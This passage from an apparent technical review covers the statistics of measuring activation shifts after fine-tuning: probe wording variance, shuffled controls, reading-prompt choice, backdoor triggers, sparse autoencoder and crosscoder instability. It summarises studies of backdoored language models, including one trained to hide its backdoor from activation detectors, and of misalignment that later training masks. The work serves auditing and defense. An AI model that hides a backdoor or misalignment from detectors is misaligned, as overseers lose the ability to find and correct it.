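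Even that is below 0.80, the usual standard for reliability, so no number of wordings would be enough with these models and four item blocks. Noël's figure of about nine wordings comes from assuming, more generously, that the models really differ as much as their published scores suggest. Those scores had a spread of 0.102, compared with 0.023 for the averages over Noël's wordings.

This assumption about published scores is hard to defend, because scores based on one wording include the interaction that the extra wordings are meant to average out. Nine is therefore probably too few for the Qwen2.5 models. When Noël treated the two framings as separate sources of variation, the requirement rose to 56 evaluation framings. OLMo-2 gives better support for a number near nine, because its models differed more and its own variance components gave a requirement of ten wordings without this assumption.

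Counting wordings that share framings as independent can overstate reliability. Treating the 36 combinations as independent gave a reliability of 0.629 for the full design, but accounting for their shared framings reduced it to 0.257. Getting nine independent wordings requires writing nine new framings for each side.

### Pipeline choices that papers leave out

Noël also wrote 12 versions of the measurement code, all consistent with a published description of the method. The versions differed in details that the description left open:

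- which layers to search for the highest score;
- whether to drop the start-of-text token and blank tokens before averaging;
- whether to shorten long prompts;
- which characters mark the end of a line.

When the code version was added as a facet, it accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single component. The reliability of the full design was 0.526 if the code version stayed fixed, but 0.041 if any of the versions was equally acceptable. During the project, a file conversion that changed only the line endings altered how the models split the text into tokens, which changed the sign of a main result.

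The 27.5% figure depends on which versions Noël chose to write, so it isn't a general estimate. But a written description of the method is clearly not enough to reproduce a score. To measure a fine-tuning shift, the analyst should run the same code on both models and publish that code with the exact prompt files.

### A direction with no content

A direction can separate test prompts from ordinary ones without representing evaluation awareness. On Noël's items, a classifier that only counted how often each word appeared separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. One group consisted of multiple-choice questions, so words such as "choices" identified it. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, likewise found that probes for evaluation awareness are highly sensitive to prompt format.

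Noël used a label-shuffled control to find out how well a meaningless direction would score. Manek's published directions came from 204 questions, each with two versions that had opposite answers. The control worked as follows:

1. For each question, subtract one version's activation from the other's.
2. Randomly keep or reverse the sign of each difference, so that the average no longer has a consistent meaning.
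3. Average the differences to get a direction.
4. Score this direction exactly like the real one, including the search for the best layer.
5. Repeat 200 times to get the average and spread of the scores.

In symbols, with activations $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the two versions and random signs $s_i = \pm 1$,

$$d(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i).$$

The shuffled directions reached 70–116% of the published scores across four models and two prompt formats. The range covers both formats because Manek's released code contained both and didn't record which one had produced the results. The published score was more than two standard deviations above the control for one model with one format and for two other models with the other format, but for no model with both.

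Part of the reason is that the score takes the best result over all layers and counts separation of either sign, so even a random direction has many chances to score well. The control shows only that much of the published score would appear without evaluation awareness; the models may still have it. Noël could not run the label-shuffled control on *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably*, but the upward trend in that study survived a weaker check. When Noël subtracted the advantage of choosing the best layer, the correlation between score and model size fell only from 0.60 to 0.56.

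Averaging over more wordings doesn't solve this problem, because they may all pick up the same irrelevant feature. In Kishore's simulation, ratings averaged over several prompts and models were highly reliable and agreed well with human ratings, yet they were still biased toward longer texts.

An analyst can use the same control for a fine-tuning shift by projecting the shift onto many shuffled directions. Choosing the sign of each pair's difference at random can fail if every pair uses the same framings. The differences then all point almost the same way, so most shuffled directions, once rescaled to length 1, will nearly match the real direction or its opposite. Reversing exactly half of the pairs avoids this because the common part cancels.

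### What carries over to a fine-tuning shift

Noël's figures can't be applied directly to fine-tuning. They compare models of different sizes, each with its own direction, while an activation shift is measured in one model before and after training. The main figures also come from only four models in one family, and the results varied greatly between families. Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the total variance in Qwen2.5, 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2. In all three families, the interaction between wording and model accounted for more variance than differences between models did.

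Noël also deliberately made the wordings different. A prompt about an agent finishing a job differs from one about a private chat in more than wording, and close paraphrases would probably give more similar results. But researchers do choose among framings this different, and the usual method has no rule for choosing one.

For a fine-tuning shift, the analyst can build one direction from the base model and use it for both readings. The main effect of wording then cancels:

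$$X_{\text{ft},w} - X_{\text{base},w} = (\nu_{\text{ft}} - \nu_{\text{base}}) + (\nu_{\text{ft},w} - \nu_{\text{base},w}) + \text{other error}.$$

The first bracket is the average shift over all wordings, and the second is the interaction. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the average activation was (3, 2) before fine-tuning and (6, 6) after it. Suppose one wording gives the direction (0.8, 0.6) and another gives (1, 0).

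| Reading | Direction (0.8, 0.6) | Direction (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Fine-tuned model | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| Shift | 4.8 | 3.0 |

The average of the two models' readings is 6.0 with one wording and 4.5 with the other. This difference of 1.5 is the main effect of wording, and it doesn't affect either shift. The shifts still differ by 1.8 because the change of wording alters the fine-tuned model's reading more than the base model's.

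Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. The choice of defining prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer. In Llama 3.3 70B, the choice of prompts explained 71.0%. Each of these effects was measured within one model, so because of the cancellation, they don't tell us how large the interaction would be after fine-tuning.

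A poor choice of prompts can produce a direction that measures the wrong thing. On one set of lies about known facts, the standard prompts gave a probe with an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing. Prompts about lying under pressure raised it to 0.697. But some of the 57 prompt pairs targeted different kinds of deception, so the 70.6% includes differences in meaning as well as wording.

The interaction is probably smaller for a fine-tune than for unrelated models, because a fine-tuned model usually resembles its base. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' responses to wording and both vary equally, averaging over $k$ wordings leaves a variance of

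$$\frac{2\sigma_{mw}^2(1-\rho)}{k}.$$

With $\rho = 0.95$, this variance is one twentieth of what it would be for two models that respond independently. But the shift may also be much smaller than the difference between two unrelated models, so it might be no easier to detect.

How much the wording matters also depends on which way fine-tuning moves the activations. If the shift is unrelated to the parts of the direction that are specific to each wording, changing those parts will hardly affect the projection. For a shift of length 5 in 4,096 dimensions, the projection would typically vary by less than 0.1. It could vary much more if fine-tuning changes the model's style, since prompt formats also differ in style. Fine-tuning on first-person stories or terse code could well change the model's style.

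The main effect cancels only if the analyst keeps the direction fixed. Building a new direction from the fine-tuned model changes the measure as well as the model being measured. Heidari and colleagues did this for successive versions of two Olmo3 models, using the same 16 prompt pairs each time. Directions from the three later versions had cosines of 0.998 or higher with one another, but their cosine with the base model's direction was only 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger one. Because the study used a single set of prompts, it can't show how these changes would depend on wording.

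### Measuring the missing interaction

No published study appears to have estimated the interaction between wording and model for a fine-tuning shift. Nghiem and colleagues came closest with a paraphrase check, but they didn't separate the variance due to wording from variance due to other sources. Other studies average over several phrasings without reporting how much the results differ between them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, for instance, combined five phrasings of each trait instruction.

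Measuring the interaction takes no extra fine-tuning if the analyst already has reruns of the suspect model and a benign control:

1. Write $k$ pairs of framings for the same trait, with new text on both sides each time, and have other people check that they mean the same thing.
2. Build one direction from each pair, using only the base model.
3. Project the average shift of the suspect runs and the average shift of the control runs on each direction.
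4. Subtract the control's projection from the suspect's, which gives one difference per wording.
5. Compute the standard deviation of the $k$ differences and divide it by $\sqrt{k}$.

The standard error due to wording is the standard deviation across wordings divided by the square root of the number of wordings. For example, if nine wordings give an average difference of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.9, the standard error is 0.9/√9 = 0.3. This standard error doesn't include training noise, which the analyst has to add when calculating a threshold.

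Two or three wordings are too few to estimate the standard deviation well, so Kishore recommends six to ten checked paraphrases. The analyst should also report the difference for every wording, because the average can be 2.0 even if the control moved further than the suspect model on one or two wordings.

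## The prompts on which the models are read

Once the analyst has a direction, they must choose the reading prompts, which are the prompts given to both models. The same fine-tune can produce a clear shift on one set of prompts and an undetectable one on another. The main choices are neutral text, prompts from the fine-tuning domain, and prompts about the suspected trait.

| Reading prompts | Example for a fine-tune on bad medical advice | Likely effect on the shift | Likely effect on the noise |
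|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | A sentence about a train timetable | Smaller, because the text has little to do with the training data | Lower, because reruns have less reason to differ |
| Fine-tuning domain | A question about a child's fever | Larger | Higher, because reruns may learn the task in different ways |
| Suspected trait | A request for help with deceiving someone | Larger if the trait changed, unless the prompt already brings it out in the base model | Higher, because models handle sensitive requests differently |

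Fine-tuning can shift activations less on prompts that already evoke the trait. Suppose the base model's projection on a direction for deceit is 2 on neutral prompts and 8 on prompts that ask for a lie, while the fine-tuned model's projections are 5 and 9. The shift is 3 on the neutral prompts but only 1 on the prompts that ask for a lie.

Models can also differ on sensitive requests for harmless reasons. Haselhorst and colleagues expect any two models that were instruction-tuned separately to differ somewhat on such prompts, because the models refuse in different ways. A shift on harmful requests therefore means little until the analyst has run a benign control on the same requests.

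### Larger shifts in the fine-tuning domain

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) compares neutral and domain prompts directly. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of models, one that describes an activation in words and one that rebuilds the activation from the description. To find out whether these autoencoders still work on fine-tuned models, the researchers measured how far activations had moved in 20 fine-tunes of each of four models. Each fine-tune had learned to conceal a different secret word.

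They scaled all activations to the same length, then computed

$$\text{shift}(x) = \frac{\|h^{\text{ft}}(x) - h^{\text{base}}(x)\|^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the mean squared distance of the base model's neutral activations from their average. The table gives the median shifts.

| Model | Neutral prompts | Prompts about the secret word | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.088 | 0.300 | 3.4 |
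| Gemma-3-12B | 0.097 | 0.263 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.101 | 0.516 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.177 | 0.720 | 4.1 |

Measured by squared distance, prompts from the fine-tune's own domain shifted activations roughly 3 to 5 times as much as neutral ones. The shifts themselves were only 1.6 to 2.3 times as long.

Part of the difference may come from the style of the prompts. The neutral set contained ten plain statements, such as one about a bakery's opening time, while the domain set contained ten prompts that tried to extract the secret word, mostly by demanding it. Demands for unrelated information would have been a closer comparison. The study also didn't repeat the same fine-tune, so we don't know how much the noise grew along with the shift.

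A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations on tokens before the user's message are the same whatever the user writes. Blasi Núñez and colleagues could often recover the secret word from these activations. Readings at these positions have no sampling error from the choice of user prompts, but they also can't show a change that appears only when the user's message contains a trigger.

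### When the noise grows faster than the shift

Chen and colleagues repeated their graph comparison on 500 function-calling prompts from the training task and got a worse result than on general text. They used the supervised fine-tune as a positive control, a case that a working method should detect. They estimated the noise from the distances between six reinforcement learning runs.

| Measurement | General text | Function-calling prompts |
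|---|---|---|
| Average distance between reinforcement learning runs | 0.037 | 0.245 |
| Standard deviation of those distances | 0.0016 | 0.0403 |
| Distance from the base to the supervised model | 0.063 | 0.288 |
| Amount by which this exceeds the average between runs | 0.025 | 0.043 |
| The same excess in standard deviations | 15.9 | 1.1 |

On the task prompts, the excess was 1.7 times as large but the noise was 25 times as large. Chen and colleagues counted an effect as resolvable if it was at least two standard deviations, which is 0.081 on these prompts. This threshold is about three times the effect they had found on general text, so the positive control failed. They drew no conclusion from the task prompts about whether reinforcement learning had changed the model.

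The supervised fine-tune seems to have mostly changed how the model processes generic text. Many of the connections the model lost ran from features for boilerplate and common function words to one very general feature for numbers and formatting. The model hardly uses those connections on function-calling prompts, so those prompts were a poor place to look for this change, even though the model had trained on similar ones.

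The noise estimate also comes from a different setting, because nobody measured reruns of the supervised recipe on the task prompts. Those reruns might have varied less than the estimate implies, in which case the supervised model's shift could have exceeded the noise.

An analyst should choose prompts the same way as a layer, by using spare fine-tunes to compare the shift with the variation between reruns. If a new set of prompts triples the shift but makes the reruns vary five times as much, the ratio of shift to variation falls by 40%.

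### How far a typo moves an activation

Small changes in the input can also produce large changes in activations. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) replaced letters in ordinary prompts with neighbouring letters on the keyboard. In three models, this rotated the activation at the mistyped word by 43–56 degrees on average but hardly changed the activation's length. The effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens.

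For scale, activations from different prompts were 34.6 degrees apart. This was measured at the end of the user's message in one Llama model, so it isn't directly comparable with the rotation at the typo itself. The next table compares several edits at the end of the message. Its last column is calculated from the rotation $\theta$, which moves an activation of unchanged length by $2\sin(\theta/2)$ times its length.

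| Change to the prompt | Tokens before the reading | Rotation | Distance as share of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing space | 10 | 3.4° | 6% |
| Wrong letter | 10 | 4.7° | 8% |
| Question mark changed to full stop | 1 | 7.9° | 14% |
| Question mark changed to slash | 1 | 26.4° | 46% |
| A different prompt | – | 34.6° | 59% |

A stray character at the end of only one model's prompts could look like a large effect of fine-tuning, so analysts should check that both models receive exactly the same tokens, including any default system prompt that the chat software adds. A typo in both models' prompts does little harm, because the analyst subtracts one reading from the other.

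Reading the activations further from the edit also helps. David and colleagues trained a probe to detect malicious prompts, with a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless ones. About three small edits per message reduced its detection rate from 97.4% to 85.4%. When they added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after each message and retrained the probe to read at the end of it, the same edits reduced detection only from 99.3% to 98.7%. Ending every reading prompt with the same text might also make a shift less noisy, but it could weaken a signal that fades over a few tokens.

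### Pairing the two models

How much noise the shared prompts remove depends on how closely the two models' readings vary together. Let $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_f$ be the standard deviations of the two models' projections across prompts, and $\rho$ their correlation. With $n$ shared prompts, the standard error of the average shift is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_f^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_b\sigma_f}{n}}.$$

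Suppose both standard deviations are 10 and the correlation $\rho$ is 0.98. With 100 shared prompts, the standard error is 0.2. If each model had its own 100 prompts, $\rho$ would be zero and the standard error would be 1.4. Reducing it to 0.2 would take 5,000 prompts per model.

The Qwen figures from Blasi Núñez and colleagues show how much pairing can matter. On the same neutral prompt, the base and fine-tuned models typically differed by 0.088. On that scale, two unrelated neutral prompts in the base model differ by 2 on average, since each contributes a variance of 1. If each model had been given different prompts, the differences between prompts would have hidden the effect of fine-tuning.

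Chen and colleagues scored how unevenly their models used their features, on a scale from 0 to 1, and also found that the score varied more with the prompts than with training. The base model scored 0.683 on general text and 0.840 on maths problems, while training changed the maths score by at most 0.0004.

### Resampling the prompts

Even with pairing, the prompts are only a sample of those the analyst could have used. A bootstrap estimates how much the result depends on that sample by repeatedly drawing new sets from the existing prompts. It normally assumes that the prompts are independent, so paraphrases need to stay together:

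1. Put prompts that are paraphrases, or that share a template, in one cluster.
2. Draw as many clusters as there are in the original set, allowing repeats.
3. For each cluster drawn, take all its prompts, with the readings from both models.
4. Recompute the average shift.
5. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If a benign control ran on the same prompts, its readings should stay with the others in step 3.

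Treating paraphrases as independent makes the error look too small. With clusters of $m$ prompts and a correlation of $r$ between shifts in the same cluster, the true variance of the average is larger than the naive estimate by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\,r.$$

Suppose an analyst writes 20 questions and five versions of each, and $r$ is 0.8. The factor is then 4.2, so the 100 prompts give about as much information as 24 independent ones, and the naive standard error is about half what it should be. Several readings from one prompt also form a cluster. Blasi Núñez and colleagues read four positions in each of ten prompts, which gives 40 readings but only ten independent prompts. They correctly bootstrapped over prompts, but ten is a small number for a bootstrap.

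Resampling can't correct for prompts that all come from an unsuitable source. Haselhorst and colleagues used one language model to write their whole test set of 518 groups of ten related prompts. The groups are natural clusters to resample, but every resample would still reflect that model's tendencies and lack the kinds of prompts it left out.

A bootstrap over prompts doesn't include training noise either. Chen and colleagues tested whether features linked to the supervised fine-tune affected the output more in the fine-tuned model than in the base. With 100 prompts, the 95% interval for the difference was −0.055 to −0.001. With 4,816 prompts and the same two models, it narrowed to −0.034 to −0.023. But when they tried another fine-tune from the same recipe, the test failed a preliminary check at that setting, so they couldn't interpret the difference.

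### Backdoors and missing triggers

A backdoor may have almost no effect on an average shift, because so few prompts contain its trigger. If a share $p$ of the reading prompts contains the trigger, the average shift is

$$\Delta = p\,\Delta_{\text{trigger}} + (1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{ordinary}}.$$

If one prompt in a thousand contains a backdoor's trigger, a shift of 20 on triggered prompts adds 0.02 to the average shift. If no prompt contains the trigger, the backdoor can be detected only through side effects on ordinary prompts.

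A small shift on prompts without the trigger is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean. Suppose 95% of clean models and 90% of backdoored models show a small shift on such prompts. An auditor who thought a model had a 10% chance of being backdoored should lower that estimate only to 9.5% after seeing a small shift.

Haselhorst and colleagues measured how much the trigger changes the result. The scores below again give the gap between the suspect and its matched clean model, in standard deviations from ordinary prompts. The near-miss prompts resembled the trigger but didn't activate the backdoor.

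| Backdoor | With trigger | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Political slant towards federal officials | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Romantic replies to distressed users | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Sexist replies to racist users | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Hostile output after a fixed marker | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Harmful compliance after a fixed suffix | 95.1 | 5.9 |
| Harmful compliance between two lines of Shakespeare | 205.1 | 33.2 |

All six backdoors stood out when the trigger was present, but for two of them, near-miss prompts scored within one standard deviation of ordinary prompts. Auditors can sometimes get close to a meaningful trigger by testing many topics. An arbitrary string has no related topics, so Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to find such a trigger from general prompts. They also warn that a clean result doesn't prove that a model has no backdoor.

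The baseline was ordinary prompts in the same pair of models, so the scores don't give a false-alarm rate for clean models. Flagging the top 5% of the 518 groups would pick out about 26 groups even in a harmless model. One control for political censorship compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2. Politically sensitive questions about China scored below average in Llama-2, but five standard deviations above ordinary prompts in Qwen2.5.

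Triggered prompts can be hard to separate by their activations without already having examples. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) studied a model that complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The main axes of variation in its activations separated triggered prompts when the data included 313 of them, but not when it included only ten. Directions computed from the change in a model's weights worked better, flagging 93–100% of triggered uses and under 1% of benign prompts across nine backdoor set-ups.

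A method's false-alarm rate per model can be much higher than its rate per prompt. If a method wrongly flags 1% of prompts, a test with 500 prompts will flag about five in a typical clean model. An auditor who rejects any model with a flagged prompt would reject nearly all clean models.

Some studies test clean models, but usually only a few. *Patronus* (2025) reports no false alarms in 15 clean models. With so few models, the true rate could be as high as 18% at 95% confidence. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which covers models that write by filling in hidden words, sets a 5% threshold on 50 clean prompts and tests it on 50 others in unpoisoned models. It reports low false-alarm rates, but with 50 prompts each false alarm changes the rate by two percentage points.

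A threshold can also produce false alarms on clean models trained with a different recipe. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that compares weights instead of activations. The method had no false alarms within one recipe, but it flagged two of six clean models in a later test that included a lower learning rate. Rescaling each model's weight change to the typical size for clean models removed both false alarms.

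All these figures come from backdoors whose makers didn't try to defeat the detector, or tried only in limited ways. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), activation-based detectors reached an AUROC above 0.94 on a simple trigger but did little better than chance on a model trained to hide its backdoor from them.

### Conditional misalignment

Fine-tuning can give a model something like a trigger that nobody intended. In conditional misalignment, harmful behaviour appears only on prompts that resemble the training context. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and harmless chat data. When code made up 20% of the data and a system prompt asked the model to write its answer as a Python string, it gave misaligned answers 31.2% of the time. Without that system prompt, the rate stayed below 2.1%, even with up to 90% insecure code.

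Further training on harmless data can hide misalignment without removing it. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour could pass the standard tests but still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues from coding. These results concern behaviour, but they suggest that measuring the activation shift only on neutral prompts could also miss the misalignment.

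Inoculation prompting adds an instruction asking for bad behaviour to the training data, so that the model is less likely to show that behaviour without the instruction. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal sign of which prompts bring the behaviour back. They fine-tuned two Qwen models on harmful advice with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt.

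They then tried many other system prompts. For each prompt $t$, they measured how closely the activations resembled those from training:

$$a(t) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \cos\big(h(q,t),\, \mu_{\text{train}}\big).$$

Here $Q$ is a set of questions, $h(q,t)$ is the activation at the last token before the answer, and $\mu_{\text{train}}$ is the average activation over the training examples. The rank correlation between this similarity and the rate of misaligned answers was 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. When similarity was measured between the texts of the prompts instead, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.51.

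This helps explain the odd earlier finding that "You write secure code" can bring back misalignment in a model inoculated with the evil-assistant prompt. The two prompts have little in common, but the model may represent them similarly. But the evidence is correlational, and Kwon and colleagues chose the layer with the highest correlation, so the correlation may be higher than it would be at a layer chosen in advance.

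An auditor who has the training data can score a large pool of prompts by this similarity and test those closest to the training context. An auditor without the data can vary the system prompt, topic and answer format, and report the shift for each context separately. If one context in ten produces a shift of 4 and the rest produce none, averaging over all ten gives only 0.4. Testing ten contexts also gives ten chances of a large shift by chance alone, so the largest shift needs the same correction as the largest across several layers.

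## Sparse dictionaries as measuring instruments

A direction can show a change only in the trait the analyst chose to measure. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into thousands of features, so the analyst can look for changes without naming a trait first. But two autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds can learn different features.

### From activations to features

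The encoder of a sparse autoencoder turns an activation $h$ into a list of feature strengths $z$, most of them zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ makes the list sparse. In a TopK autoencoder, for example, it keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is strongest.

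An analyst can compare models with such a dictionary in two main ways. The first is to train one dictionary on the base model, run both models' activations through it, and see which features became stronger or weaker. Wang and colleagues found their toxic-persona feature this way. The second is to train a crosscoder, which is a dictionary trained on both models at once.

Two dictionaries can describe the same shift differently. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the average activation moved from (3, 2) to (6, 6). If one dictionary has features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), its first feature rises by 3 and its second by 4. If another has features along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), its first feature rises by 5 and its second doesn't change. Both dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly, but an analyst using the first dictionary would report two changed features, while an analyst using the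 second would report only one.

### How many features survive a new seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed for the starting weights. They matched each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other and counted the pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both their encoder and decoder directions. In dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared.

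The often-quoted 30% comes from one large dictionary and is not a general rate. Paulo and Belrose found that 42% of features were shared for a dictionary with 32,768 features on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Even when they compared nine dictionaries for that model, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training.

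In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured the stability of each feature separately. They trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and, for each feature, counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction whose cosine similarity with the feature's own was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. In the table, a feature is stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

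| Dictionary type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, gave the most stable dictionary but the worst reconstruction. Even after 10 billion tokens of training, about 8% of the features in TopK dictionaries were unstable.

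Unstable features mattered less to the model than stable ones. Removing them barely affected its next-token predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable features. But they were also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. A feature for a rare harmful behaviour may also be active rarely, so an auditor can't assume that it will be stable.

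Features can be compared by the effect of removing them as well as by their directions. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether the effect of removing a feature carries over to dictionaries trained with other seeds. In three settings with vision models, 50, 211 and 368 of 640 sampled features (8%, 33% and 58%) passed in all four other dictionaries. Because the share varies this much, an analyst should measure stability in the dictionary they are using.

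### Stable spans, unstable features

The span of a set of features is every vector you can make by adding multiples of their directions. In the two-coordinate example, both dictionaries span the whole plane, although they share no features. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, where the main axes of the unstable features from one seed also described those from other seeds well.

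They reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where they knew the true features. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and 20 lay in a single plane. Dictionaries with different seeds nearly always recovered the 80, but a learned feature for the plane reappeared in another dictionary only about 25% of the time. The plane can be divided in many equally good ways, and the seed determines which one training finds. The experiment shows that this explanation is possible, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in a real model.

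An analyst could therefore measure how much of a shift lies in the span of a group of features, instead of tracking each one. If $P$ projects onto the span, that share is

$$\frac{\|P\Delta\|^2}{\|\Delta\|^2}.$$

For a shift in a random direction, the expected share is $r/H$, where $r$ is the dimension of the span and $H$ that of the whole space. In GPT-2, the unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so even a random shift would lie mostly within their span. The measure is informative only for a much smaller group of features.

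### The top feature can change without a new dictionary

Ranking features adds another source of instability. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for features that were stronger when GPT-2 small failed at the simple task of completing a sentence in which one named person gives an object to another. Of 24,576 features, 146 differed significantly between failures and successes. The strongest, labeled "cryptographic keys", ranked first in only one of five seeded runs.

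Here the seeds changed the prompts but not the model or the dictionary. Chen and colleagues cite this result alongside the 30% overlap, but it is evidence about the choice of prompts, not dictionary seeds. The top ten features in the original run had nearly equal effect sizes, from 2.66 to 2.93 standard deviations, so small changes in the prompts could easily reorder them.

The pattern behind the ranking was much more stable. GPT-2 failed 75–93% of the prompts about "the keys" in every run, and the top feature was mostly detecting that word. Removing the feature didn't improve accuracy on those prompts, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%. A classifier that used the raw activations predicted failure about as well as one that used the top 100 features, with AUROCs of 0.929 and 0.927.

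### How a crosscoder mislabels a shared feature

A crosscoder gives each feature $j$ one strength, $f_j(x)$, on a text $x$ but two decoder vectors, one for each model. If the base model's vector has almost no length, the feature appears to exist only in the fine-tuned model. The usual score compares the two lengths:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{ft}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right).$$

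A score of 1 means that only the fine-tuned model uses the feature, and 0.5 means that both use it equally. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the L1 penalty can push the score to 1 for a feature that both models have. The penalty for each feature is

$$f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|\right).$$

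The first error is complete shrinkage, where the penalty reduces the base model's vector to zero. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and contributes $b$ to a model's activations along one direction. For a vector of length $n$ and a penalty weight $\lambda$, the loss is $(b-n)^2 + \lambda n$, which is smallest at $n = b - \lambda/2$, or at $n = 0$ if that value is negative. With $\lambda = 0.6$, a contribution of 1 in the fine-tuned model gives a length of 0.7, but a contribution of 0.3 in the base model gives zero. The score is 1 instead of the correct 0.85, so the feature looks new although the base model already had it.

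In the second error, latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with a separate feature for each model. One shared feature adds $f_j(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|)$ to the L1 penalty, and two separate features with the same strength and vectors add the same total. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared feature.

To find mislabelled features, Minder and colleagues used a check called latent scaling. They took the fine-tuned model's vector for a feature and found the multiple of it, $\beta$, that best fitted each model's activations. The ratio of the two multiples simplifies to

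$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{ft}}} = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{ft}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x_i)}{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{ft}} \cdot h^{\text{ft}}(x_i)}.$$

A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. Computing the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed shows which error occurred, because a shrunken feature appears in the missed part and a decoupled one appears in the reconstructed part.

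Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Their L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as belonging only to the chat model, but most of them had one or both errors. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features instead of penalising their lengths. Under this limit, splitting a concept across two features uses two of the active places instead of one, and nothing pushes a short vector towards zero. The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features showed almost no sign of either error.

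Crosscoders can also miss a feature that really is new, because they have to reconstruct both models' activations and so training favours shared features. To counter this, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved part of the dictionary for each model. On artificial data with known features, averaged over five seeds, their version found more of the features that belonged to one model. It usually also produced more false positives, some of which were shared features. They consider this a good trade-off for a safety audit, where a missed feature is worse than a false positive, but the extra false positives make it more important to test the method on models without a real difference.

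### A null test with one pair of models

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Delta-Crosscoder*. Their crosscoder adds a training term for the difference between the two models' activations and reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that aren't shared. Because this design strongly emphasizes differences, they checked whether it would produce false ones.

The researchers trained the dictionary on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each feature's score was its decoder length for one model divided by the sum of its decoder lengths for both, so 0.5 means no difference. All the non-shared features scored between 0.492 and 0.506, and steering the model with any one of them had no systematic effect. After real fine-tuning, a few features scored far from the rest.

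This result doesn't support the claim that the method produces no false positives. If $n$ independent null tests give no false alarm, the highest false-alarm rate $q$ consistent with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05.$$

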